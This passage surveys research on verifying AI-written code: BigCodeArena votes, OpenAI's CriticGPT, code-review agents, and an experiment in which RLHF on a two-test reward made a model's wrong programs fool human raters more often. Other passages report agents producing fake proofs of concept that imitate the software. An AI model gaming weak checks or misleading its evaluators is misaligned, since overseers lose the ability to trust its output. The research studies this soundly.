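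Researchers who program often face that problem, since they may not know in advance what the correct result looks like. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts in which researchers described one task and how they had judged the AI's code. In 53% of the accounts the researcher had run the code, and in 3% the researcher mentioned automated tests. The researchers' confidence in their judgement was associated with their trust in the tool and in their own ability to do the task, but not reliably with the checks they reported.

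## BigCodeArena: collecting votes after people have run both programs

BigCodeArena, the public voting website described in the first section, runs both programs before it shows them to anyone, whereas programmers who check model-written code in their own work choose whether to run it. Zhuo and colleagues opened the site in February 2025 and built it on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers as text. They argue that people need to see code run in order to judge it reliably. Their data show that people's votes depend partly on what the programs did. The study had no group of voters who only read the code, so it can't show whether seeing the programs run made votes more accurate.

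### One session, from prompt to vote

In one session that the paper describes, a user asked for a website for planning events and collecting replies to invitations. The site handles such a request in six steps:

1. It draws two models and hides their names. It draws established models equally often, and new ones more often until they have enough votes.
2. It sends both models the request together with standing instructions. They must explain their solution and then write a complete program in a single file, using a framework that the site can run.
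3. It finds the code in each answer and uses the language tag on the code block to choose an environment.
4. It reads the program's import statements to see which libraries it needs, and installs any that are missing.
5. It runs each program in its own sandbox, with limits on time and memory so that an endless loop cannot hold up the session.
6. It shows the two results side by side, along with the code.

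BigCodeArena runs programs in eight environments. React, Vue and "Core Web" display web pages, Streamlit and Gradio turn Python scripts into interactive pages, PyGame runs games, and Mermaid draws diagrams from text descriptions. The eighth is an interpreter, which runs ordinary programs and returns their printed output and plots. Together they cover ten languages, including Python, JavaScript, C++ and Rust.

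The site shows both results together, once both models have finished writing and both programs have run. Otherwise the faster model's page would appear first, and the user might settle on it while waiting for the other. The vote would then partly measure speed, though Zhuo and colleagues don't test how large this effect would be.

The user can now try both programs, edit the code, or ask both models for changes. The user with the event planner first created a test event by choosing a date from the calendar and entering a time and a video call link. The user then complained that the page was "very boring looking" and asked for more emojis and brighter colours. When the new versions were ready, the user created an event with a fuller description and checked that it appeared in the list of upcoming events. Zhuo and colleagues interpret this as a shift from checking whether the program works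 to checking how pleasant it is to use.

The user then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both bad", and only afterwards learns which models wrote the programs. Optional votes cover correctness, efficiency, design, maintainability and explainability. The site stores the prompts, the environments, the execution results and the votes. For programs with a graphical interface, it also records every click, key press, scroll and window resize, with the time and position. The researchers suggest that these recordings could be used to train models to test web applications the way people do.

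A correct program can fail in BigCodeArena if a library does not install or the sandbox lacks something the program needs. The voter then sees a broken program and may vote against it, which would be a false negative.

### Other tools for choosing or checking code

WebDev Arena, from the team behind Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to websites alone. The programmer Simon Willison's short blog post *WebDev Arena* describes two rendered pages side by side and points out that the site really tested models on three particular web tools (React, TypeScript and Tailwind). *Text Arena (Coding)*, a description of the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, reports that users also saw applications with errors, so some votes probably went against programs that crashed and others against dull designs.

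Its successor, Code Arena, has models create and edit files over several steps, according to Arena, the company that runs it. The user watches the application take shape in a live preview, whereas in BigCodeArena nobody sees either result early. Arena stores each model's response time with the vote, which makes it possible to check later whether users prefer faster models.

Copilot Arena collects votes inside a code editor. According to *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026), it offers programmers two completions of the code they are writing, and they pick one to insert. They compare source code, not running programs. Not seeing the programs run matters less here than it would on BigCodeArena, because the two completions in the paper's sample differ by a median of only five lines and the programmer already knows the surrounding file.

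Paid raters may have a code runner too. Labelbox, which sells data-labelling software, builds one into the form where raters write and evaluate responses. When a rater asks for a run, the system detects the language, starts a container for it, returns the printed output, any errors and warnings, and the running time, and then deletes the container (Apollonin, 2024, *Code Runner*). Labelbox's *Code and grammar assistance* lists Python and JavaScript as the supported languages and says that raters can also run code they have written themselves.

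Output of this kind suits a function like the median in the first section, but it is less useful for the event planner, where the rater needs to see a page and click on it. Labelbox's raters also have to press the button to run the code, whereas BigCodeArena runs it for every voter.

### Who voted, and on what

Over five months, the site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses. The conversations involved ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. All ten are now well behind the best models, so the results are more useful as evidence about voting than for choosing a model.

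Zhuo and colleagues advertised the site in open-source communities. They paid nobody, but users got free access to the models. They also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, gave them guidelines, and asked them to vary their prompts and continue each conversation for at least two exchanges. The paper credits 15 of its authors with data annotation, so the volunteers were apparently co-authors.

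For the ranking, the researchers dropped sessions that had fewer than two exchanges or in which no code had run, leaving 4,731 votes. Since the volunteers had to complete two exchanges anyway, the rule probably removed fewer of their sessions than of other people's. Their share of the final votes, which the paper does not report, may therefore be large.

Website design made up 36% of the prompts, problem solving 23%, games 16%, scientific computing 14%, creative coding 8% and diagrams 3%. The volunteers' experience did not closely match this mix. Most had used Python for at least three years, but only four of the 15 listed a year or more of JavaScript or TypeScript, the main languages of interactive websites. Someone who doesn't know the language can still tell whether a button works, but is less likely to notice that the code behind it is fragile.

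Most people tested the programs only briefly. They interacted for 30 seconds or less in 72% of the 5,557 sessions with usable recordings of clicks and key presses, and for more than two minutes in only 5.5%. The average React session had about six clicks. That is enough to notice a blank page or a dead button, but people could easily miss a fault that appears only after an unusual entry.

To see whether other people would have voted the same way, Zhuo and colleagues gave 470 of the sessions to two experts with more than five years of experience. The experts did not know the original votes. They ran all the code, tried out the results, and had ten minutes for each decision. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to pairs of programs that both worked but handled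 input or error messages differently, so the choice depended on what the person happened to try.

They also report kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The experts' kappas with the original votes were 0.61 and 0.72. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 50% in both cases, as expected for a choice between two options. The agreement figures therefore probably leave out ties, which are often the hardest cases.

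### Turning votes into a ranking

In the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, each model has a strength β. Leaderboards usually print these strengths on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeBench*, who run a similar voting site for 3D models, spell out the conversion: one unit of β equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. The formula then becomes

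p(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is model i's score minus model j's.

LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* of 29 December 2025 ranks models by votes from Code Arena. An Anthropic model is first with 1512 points, and an OpenAI model is second with 1480. For this 32-point difference, the formula gives the leader an expected win rate against the second model of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.08)), or about 54.6%.

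BigCodeArena's ranking counts both a tie and a "both bad" vote as half a win for each model. Two models that both fail on a request therefore get the same credit as two that both succeed. A high rank means people preferred a model's programs to those of other models, not that its programs usually worked.

To estimate the margin of error due to chance variation in votes, Zhuo and colleagues refitted the strengths on 100 random samples of their data, in which the same vote could appear more than once, and measured the spread of the results. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the order changed little when the researchers kept only pairs of programs that had run in the same environment. A model's overall score can miss differences between programming languages, as with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which ranked in the middle overall but had the highest win rate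 for Rust.

Close contests need far more votes than the site collected. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates the number of decisive votes (votes for A or B) needed for a 90% chance of detecting a real preference, at the usual 5% significance level, as

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²,

where δ is the distance from an even split. For the two leaders in the example above, δ is 0.046 and n is about 1,250. Ten models form 45 pairs, so BigCodeArena's 4,731 votes come to an average of 105 per pair, including ties.

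Lee also analysed BigCodeArena's published votes and found that in 27 of 66 pairs the split was no wider than 60 to 40. (Sixty-six pairs require at least twelve models, so the published data seem to include some that the paper does not rank.) More than half of those close pairs would need over a thousand decisive votes each. The Bradley–Terry formula helps because it also uses the two models' results against other models, but small differences are still hard to detect. Running both programs does not solve this problem either, because people may still disagree about which one they like, and finding a slight majority would take a larger number of careful voters.

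### Predicting the votes with and without execution results

Zhuo and colleagues turned the 4,731 votes into BigCodeReward, a test for judge models. The judge gets the user's prompts and the last answer from each model, and predicts whether the person voted for A, for B or for neither (the test merges "tie" and "both bad"). In one condition it gets only the code, and in the other it also gets the printed output, any error messages and a screenshot.

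Of the 15 judge models, 13 predicted more votes correctly with the execution results. The table shows a selection.

| Judge model | Code only | Code and execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 44.2% | 46.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

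These models were available in 2025, when several were already old. Even with execution results, the best of them predicted about a third of the votes incorrectly.

The paper says the gains were largest for diagrams and games and smaller for problem solving, but its figures only partly support this. Averaged over the 13 models that improved, the gain was about 14 percentage points for diagrams, 7 for scientific computing and problem solving, 5 for games, and 3 for websites and creative coding. The diagram figure is uncertain because diagrams account for only about 150 of the votes. The pattern still makes sense, because the judge models saw a single screenshot taken before anyone clicked. Such a screenshot shows a whole diagram but only the opening view of a website, which the voters had clicked through.

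Screenshots probably also explain why two models, InternVL3-78B and InternVL3-38B, got worse, because a screenshot helps only a judge that can interpret it. Both models improved on problem solving, where the results are more often text, but on websites InternVL3-78B fell from 60.0% to 42.9%.

In some cases, execution results made no difference to the judge models' choices. In one published example, two programs find a path through a grid, and the person voted for B. All 15 judge models chose A without execution results. With them, 14 chose A again and one gave no usable answer. The data don't show whether the models or the voter missed something.

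Newer work has raised the scores only a little. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, tested judges on 3,785 of the BigCodeReward votes, with execution results included. When asked only for a verdict, Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model, predicted 57.7% of the votes, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-32B predicted 60.4%. Their method has the judge list what matters for the task, compare the two programs on each point, and discard any verdict that changes when the programs swap places. It also gives the judge written advice on what voters tend to care about. Either the judge or a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, extracted this advice from the remaining votes. Gemma did best with its own advice, at 64.5%, and Qwen with Sonnet's, at 66.3%.

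For Qwen, the advice alone accounted for 4.0 of the 5.9 points gained, which suggests part of the problem was the judge's criteria rather than the information it had. Li and colleagues used mid-sized open models as judges, so their results do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

Mittal and colleagues found similar differences when they compared the preferences of 13 judge models with programmers' choices, including those on Copilot Arena. For code completions, the models gave more weight than the programmers did to functional soundness and less to clarity. In chats, the models preferred longer explanations, while the programmers preferred shorter ones. Because of such differences, a judge could mispredict these votes even if it assessed correctness perfectly.

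Many of the models also changed some of their choices when the two answers were swapped. On code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the programmer in 68% of the cases where it chose the same answer in both orders. Its agreement across all cases was only 56%, because a choice that changed with the order counted as wrong. *WebDevJudge* (2025) tested model judges on web applications and found that they could not yet replace human evaluation, whether they read the code or operated the application themselves.

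Zhuo and colleagues built an automatic version of their site, AutoCodeArena, because collecting human votes takes months. It runs programs for 600 prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges each model's result against GPT-4.1's. GPT-5 came first in 2025, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tied for second. The judge is told not to penalise a program for a failure the environment caused, a protection that human votes on BigCodeArena don't have.

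This same judge predicted 62.2% of the human votes on BigCodeReward. Many of its mistakes will cancel out over 600 prompts if they favour no particular model, but not if they consistently favour a certain style. The researchers removed the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the ranking in case it favoured its own answers, but they kept the other Claude models, which may write in a similar style.

### Whether running the code improved the votes

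Zhuo and colleagues see the higher scores on BigCodeReward as support for collecting votes through execution. But the judges had to predict the votes of people who had seen the programs run. Giving a judge the same results gives it more of the information behind those votes, so it should predict them better whether they were right or wrong. If every voter simply chose the more colourful page, a judge with screenshots would predict the votes much better than a judge with only the code, but that wouldn't mean the votes were accurate.

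The judge's instructions also differed between the two conditions. Without execution results, the judge was told to focus "purely on code quality, structure, and theoretical correctness", while with them it was told to consider the output and the visual result as well. Some of the gain may come from directing the judge towards what voters care about. A cleaner comparison would have used the same instructions in both conditions.

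The experts mostly reached the same verdicts as the original voters, but both groups had seen the programs run, so their agreement doesn't answer the question either. A second pair of experts would have to judge from the source code alone to show whether people agree less when they haven't seen the programs run.

Mittal and colleagues had several people judge 30 examples from each of three kinds of task, and compared the majority's choice with the original user's. The two matched in 83% of code completions, 70% of chats and 67% of edits to existing code. The figures for chats and edits are lower than BigCodeArena's 80% and 86%, but the comparison is rough because the tasks were different and one example changes a percentage by more than three points.

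A comparison of leaderboards suggests that running the programs may not have changed people's judgement much. Zhuo and colleagues calculated how closely other rankings matched BigCodeArena's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The figure was 0.68 for the coding questions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the text of the answers, and 0.43 for BigCodeBench, which runs Python programs against tests. If execution had greatly changed people's judgement, one might expect BigCodeBench to be the closer match. But this is weak evidence, because the comparison covers ten models at most and BigCodeBench has none of the websites and games that people voted on in BigCodeArena.

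For some requests, running the programs clearly helps people choose between them. In the paper's opening example, two models wrote reasonable-looking code for a gallery website, but only one of the pages was attractive and functional. Few people could have predicted that layout from the source. It is much less clear how much running the code helps with a sorting function or a financial calculation, where a wrong answer may look just like the right one.

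An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning voters to see either the source code alone or the source code and the running programs. It would also need an independent judgment to compare both groups' votes against, such as a thorough inspection by specialists. BigCodeArena's discarded sessions could not replace this experiment, because their users or requests may have differed from the rest in other ways that could account for any difference in votes.

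### The pull of appearance

Running a program shows voters how it behaves, but it also draws their attention to how it looks. About 63% of BigCodeArena's prompts asked for websites, games, creative work or diagrams, which people judge largely by eye. Arena tells its own voters to consider design, taste and aesthetics as well as whether the application works.

It is reasonable for voters to consider appearance. Someone who asks for an event planner wants a pleasant one, and the user who complained about a boring page was stating a real requirement. The problem comes when developers use the vote as evidence of correctness. For example, one event planner might have bright colours but lose every event when the user closes the page, while another is plain but saves them. A person who creates one event and looks at the list will see both programs work, and will probably choose the colourful one.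 A reward model trained on many such votes would learn to give colourful programs higher scores.

Gao and colleagues' site, 3DCodeArena, shows how closely votes can follow appearance. Models write scripts for Blender, a 3D graphics program, and people vote on the objects the scripts produce. Software also measured how similar pictures of each object were to pictures of a reference object. Across 12 models, one of these similarity scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from about 3,100 human votes. That is reassuring for 3D objects, because their appearance is most of what the user asked for, but a high similarity score for an event-planning program would not show whether the program saves events.

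3DCodeArena also shows voters only pairs in which both scripts ran successfully, and reports separately how often each model's scripts ran, so a crash never affects a vote. On BigCodeArena, a vote against a program can reflect a crash, a dislike of the design, or both. The optional votes on correctness and design separate the two only when the voter fills them in.

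## OpenAI's code reviewers: bugs missed by people who could run the code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data to review Python programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per review, whereas most BigCodeArena voters tried out the programs for half a minute or less. The contractors could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. They still caught substantially fewer bugs than language models that reviewed the same programs.

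The main model was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to write critiques. A critique is a list of comments on a program, each attached to a quoted passage of the code. CriticGPT could read the programs but not run them. OpenAI hoped that raters who were given its critiques would label code more accurately.

### Planting bugs to create a known answer

Most requests to ChatGPT come without tests to check a reviewer against, so McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant the bugs:

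1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. This description serves as the known answer.
3. The contractor asks a critic model for three critiques and checks that at least one of them misses the bug.
4. Models and other contractors write critiques of the altered program.
5. Contractors compare four critiques side by side, without knowing who wrote them, and score each from 1 to 7 on several questions. These include whether it mentions the planted bug, whether it misses other severe problems, and whether it contains invented problems or "nitpicks".

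The third step, which the researchers did not strictly enforce, favoured bugs that are hard for models to detect. There was no similar filter for bugs that are hard for people to detect, so the selection probably put the models at a disadvantage. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on planted bugs, but ordinary ChatGPT also caught substantially more of them than the contractors did.

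A reviewer who misses a planted bug but finds another real one still scores low on catching planted bugs, because only the planted bug is known in advance. People may also plant different bugs from those that models produce. The researchers therefore used a second set of programs containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier rater had noticed and described. These bugs were less severe and easier to find, as one would expect of bugs that someone had already caught.

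### Why the contractors missed them

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time on the planted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the contractors' weaker results. The most important is that their reviews were shorter and made fewer points. The contractors also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. An execution environment does little to make up for missing knowledge, because the rater may not recognise a wrong result.

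Everyone in the main review task was allowed to run the code, but the paper doesn't report how often they did. Access to an execution environment did not bring these contractors up to the models' level, but without a group that lacked access, the paper can't show how many bugs they would have missed without it. In a side experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a programming-contest problem and could not run either. Critiques did not significantly help them. This experiment doesn't measure the benefit of execution either, because no comparable group could run the solutions.

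The programs were also short, with training examples averaging 300 to 400 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). McAleese and colleagues expect that some people could outperform the models, but the contractors they tested were representative of the people whose labels trained ChatGPT.

### What a critique adds to a run

One request in the paper asks for a function that opens a file but refuses access to anything outside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer, in shortened form, was:

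```python
import os

def get_file_object(path):
    safe_dir = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith(safe_dir):
        raise PermissionError("Outside /safedir")
    return open(full_path)
```

A rater who runs the function will probably try one file inside the folder and one outside it, such as `/etc/passwd`. The function opens the first and refuses the second. A more suspicious rater might try `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder". The function refuses that too, because `abspath` first simplifies the path to `/etc/passwd`.

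CriticGPT's critique pointed out that `startswith` compares only the beginning of the text. The path `/safedir_old/keys.txt` also begins with `/safedir`, so the function opens it. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, can also lead out of the folder.

A rater who has read this comment can confirm it in a minute by creating a folder called `/safedir_old`, putting a file in it and calling the function to open that file. Without the file, the function would only report that it could not find one, and the rater might mistake that error for a refusal to open it.

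Running the code can also test the suggested fix. The critique recommends comparing whole folder names with a function called `commonpath`. This stops `/safedir_old`, but the link still works because neither `abspath` nor `commonpath` checks where a link leads. The critique also mentions "a more robust method" as an alternative, but a rater who tried only `commonpath` would find that it fixes half the problem.

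Models benefit from the same combination. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had a small coding model revise its solutions to programming-contest problems. The revised solutions were correct 8.4% of the time when the model first wrote a critique without running the code, 9.0% when it received only the raw execution results, and 11.8% when it used those results to write a critique.

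### Invented bugs and mixed teams

Critiques also contain false claims, and raters cannot refute all of them by running the code. In another of the paper's examples, CriticGPT reviews functions that encrypt and decrypt a message. One of its comments is that the code ignores the authentication tag, a value used to detect whether anyone has altered the message. A rater can confirm this by changing one byte of the encrypted message, because the program then decrypts it to the wrong text without raising an error.

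A second comment is that the code imports the encryption library PyCryptodome under the wrong name, `Crypto` instead of `Cryptodome`. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in this critique is invented, and this is the most likely one, because `Crypto` is the library's standard name. A reviewer could settle this by checking the library's manual, but not by running the functions.

When contractors worked with CriticGPT, its critique appeared in the form where they wrote their own. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added new ones. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than critiques written by people alone. Other contractors preferred the joint critique to an unaided person's 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's own. The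 contractors working with CriticGPT therefore helped mainly by removing bad comments.

According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models, but they did not test this by training a model on the assisted labels.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), an independent experiment, found less benefit from model-written reviews. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 programs and had 29 developers complete 72 reviews. The developers could run the programs, which came with basic tests. Those who started from a GPT-4 review kept 89% of its points and found more low-severity problems, but not more high-severity ones. They also focused on the parts of the code it mentioned.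 Even a review that listed every planted problem saved no time, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code.

The two experiments planted different kinds of problems, which may explain part of the difference. Most of the problems that Tufano and colleagues planted, such as duplicated code or an inaccurate comment, made the code harder to maintain but didn't make it wrong.

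### Critics that run code

OpenAI later let the critic run code itself. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They gave GPT-5 access to the whole codebase and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Because they added both at once, the improvement may have come mainly from seeing more of the code.

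They aim for comments that make the following quantity as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A run can improve this result by letting the critic drop a comment that turns out to be false, and by giving the developer a demonstration to repeat, which makes a true comment easier to check. Comments can otherwise be hard to check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Trębacz had once needed an hour to see that a comment on Trębacz's own code was right.

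A model that can run code may still not run the code it is judging. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra to explain and fix any fault in each of 300 HumanEval programs. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version. Those runs could show that the correction worked, but not that the original was wrong.

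The agent rejected all 157 buggy programs, but also 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). Without any tools, GPT-6 Luna, a chat model from the same company, rejected 17% of the correct ones. Some of these rejections may have been justified. Across the whole study, which also covered other problems and Java, Farrag found that 79 of 424 programs labelled correct failed on a valid input. Many of these faults were found because a model had rejected the program and someone then ran it on an input that made it fail.

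Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyPoC*, found a similar problem in larger software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They gave coding agents written bug reports, some of them false, and asked for a proof of concept, a script or input that triggers the bug. The agents could answer that no proof was possible, but they often produced proofs that didn't work, including programs that imitated the software without running the faulty part.

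AnyPoC divides the work between several agents. One checks the report's claims against the code, and another writes the proof and runs it. A third reruns the proof in a fresh workspace, without seeing the second agent's reasoning, and relies on its own results. The table shows the results for 96 reports from the projects' public bug trackers, half of them real bugs and half false reports.

| | False reports rejected (of 48) | Real bugs proved (of 48) | Real bugs rejected (of 48) |
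|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 17 | 2 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 40 | 24 | 19 |
| Codex | 8 | 24 | 7 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 47 | 26 | 21 |

(The researchers also tested 96 model-written reports. The false ones in that group were reports that AnyPoC had already rejected, which gave it an advantage.)

AnyPoC was much better at rejecting false reports, but it also rejected about 40% of the real bugs. A working proof shows that a bug exists, but a failed attempt may only mean that the agent did not find the right input or setup. For the same reason, a rater who cannot reproduce a critic's claim should not treat it as refuted.

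Some commercial tools are now designed to provide this kind of evidence. Anthropic says its most thorough code reviewer independently reproduces every finding before reporting it. The review agent described in OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) starts the changed program, uses it as a customer would, and attaches its commands, their output and screenshots.

These checks cover the faults a reviewer reports, but not the ones it overlooks. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a further check of the labels. Although the models could write and run their own tests, they accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and its effort setting.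 The true rates may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

### When a run does not settle the dispute

Even when a run shows that two programs behave differently, someone has to decide which behaviour the request calls for. Farrag compared programs labelled correct with versions that models had proposed as fixes. In 82 cases, a generated input made the two return different results. The request allowed that input in 64 of these cases. Of those 64, the request supported the fix's result in 57 and the original's in two, and five were unclear even with both results available.

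*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes how Meta's engineers faced the same question when they used models to write tests for proposed changes. A test may fail because the change introduced a bug, or because the developer meant to change the behaviour. The engineers examined 600 such failures by hand to find patterns that indicate a false alarm. When a failure looked like a real bug, they asked the developer who wrote the change and its reviewers whether it was one.

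A critic may also point to the right place but give the wrong explanation. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced or left behind a security flaw. In 68% of misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but described a different fault. A developer who tests the described fault may find nothing and leave the real flaw in place.

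## Raters who write their own tests: an experiment with programming problems

McAleese and colleagues let their contractors run code but did not report how often they ran it. Wen and colleagues measured how long their raters worked, how many tests they wrote, and how their labels compared with the results of much larger test suites. They then trained a model on a check that imitated the raters' tests and had people label the new model's programs. The raters' error rate, as defined in the first section, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, although they spent slightly longer on each program.

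### How the raters worked

The programs were answers to problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. Each program usually reads text input and prints an answer. Each problem has a reference solution and, on average, 34 unit tests.

The researchers hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and had each judge ten practice programs. They then dropped ten people whose answers looked like ChatGPT's or who had been careless, for example by giving a program input in the wrong format and then marking the program wrong. The ten who remained all had experience with Python, and some had also practised competitive programming.

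A rater had ten minutes to read a problem and a program, write test inputs and run the program on them. The page blocked copying to stop raters from pasting the code into ChatGPT. The rater then chose one of five answers, from "wrong" with 100% confidence to "correct" with 100% confidence. The researchers counted "correct" at 75% or 100% as approval and everything else, including "unsure", as rejection.

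Raters earned $9 for a right answer at full confidence and $4 at 75%, $2 for "unsure", and, for a wrong answer, $2 at 75% and $1 at full confidence. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure", but these amounts discouraged any kind of caution. A rater with an even chance of being right could expect $5 for claiming full confidence, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for "unsure". Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability. The approvals and rejections are more trustworthy, because raters still earned the most on average by picking the more likely answer.

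### Few tests against many

In a pilot, the raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program. They kept the inputs simple, avoiding large numbers and complicated strings. This is understandable, since they had to work out each expected output by hand.

One APPS problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. A ticket costs 25 roubles, and each person pays with a note of 25, 50 or 100. Suppose a program checks only whether the clerk has enough money in total. It correctly answers "yes" for a queue paying 25, 25, 50 and "no" for 25, 100, and a rater might well stop testing there. But it wrongly answers "yes" for 25, 50, 50. When the third person reaches the clerk, the clerk has only a single 50-rouble note and can't give 25 in change.

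If a wrong program fails on a share q of all inputs, and someone picks k inputs at random, the chance that it passes every test is

(1 − q)^k.

| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Chance of passing 2 tests | Chance of passing 34 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 81% | 3% |
| 2% | 96% | 50% |

Raters don't choose tests at random. A rater who thinks of 25, 50, 50 needs only one test, while a rater who sticks to easy inputs could write ten and learn very little. Even 34 tests miss some bugs, and EvalPlus found the same problem in HumanEval's smaller suites.

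The experiment used three measures of whether a program was correct:

- **The full suite.** The program passes every APPS test for the problem.
- **The human label.** A rater approves the program within ten minutes.
- **The training signal.** The program passes the two simplest APPS tests for the problem, meaning the two that the largest number of the starting model's programs passed.

The researchers had too few human labels of programs to train a reward model, so for the training signal they built a check that resembled what they had seen raters do in the pilot.

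The two-test signal had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels. The correlation between two humans judging the same programs was 0.63, so the signal predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater did. The full suite's correlation with the human labels was only 0.49. The labels therefore matched success on two easy tests more closely than correctness, even though the raters were trying to judge correctness and earned more when they got it right.

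### Training on two tests

The researchers first trained a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder to imitate reference solutions, then used reinforcement learning to make it pass the two simplest tests more often. Raters judged programs from the model before and after reinforcement learning, for 250 problems. They didn't know which version had written a program, and no rater saw the same problem twice.

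| | Before training on two tests | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that disagreed with the full suite | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that raters approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. Anyone with only the human labels would have concluded that the model had become much better at programming.

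The researchers computed the false positive rate only on problems that both versions had failed, so the new model's wrong answers were also harder to recognise than the old one's on the same problems. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change either, since the raters used more than nine of their ten minutes on average and wrote slightly more, and slightly more varied, tests for the new model's programs.

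In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) ran the starting model themselves and found that about 35% of its programs were correct, which they describe as similar to the original result. At that rate, someone who rejected every program without reading it would be wrong about 35% of the time. The raters did slightly better than that before the training and clearly worse after it, when their error rate was 45.7%.

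### Training on the full suite

The researchers also trained a version of the model that was rewarded only when its program passed every APPS test, and raters judged its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. This time correctness improved. The false positive rate rose far less than it had under the two-test signal, and the raters' confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

This comparison makes the experiment useful for anyone who collects labels. How much harder the programs became to judge after reinforcement learning depended on how thoroughly the training signal checked them, so the increase was not inevitable.

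The experiment also shows why agreement with human raters is a poor reason to trust a training signal. The two-test check met the usual standard for replacing the raters, since it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but it had the same gaps in coverage as their own tests. A model could raise its score on the check without writing programs that were more correct, and the raters were unlikely to notice because they were checking much the same things.

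A labelling team that measured its false positive rate once, on the current model's programs, would have recorded 29.6% in this experiment. Training on such labels can change which mistakes the model makes, so the old figure may no longer apply. The team would have to measure the rate again on the new model's programs, using tests that were not used in training.

### How far to trust the result

Nine of the ten raters made more errors on the trained model's programs. The researchers' t-test, which compares the average change with how much the change varied between raters, gave p = .049, barely under the usual threshold of .05. With so few raters, a different result from one of them could have pushed p above the threshold. I would trust the direction of the change more than its size.

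If training made no difference, nine or more of ten raters would move in the same direction only about 2% of the time. But the raters all judged programs from the same pair of models, so neither calculation shows whether a second training run would have had the same effect.

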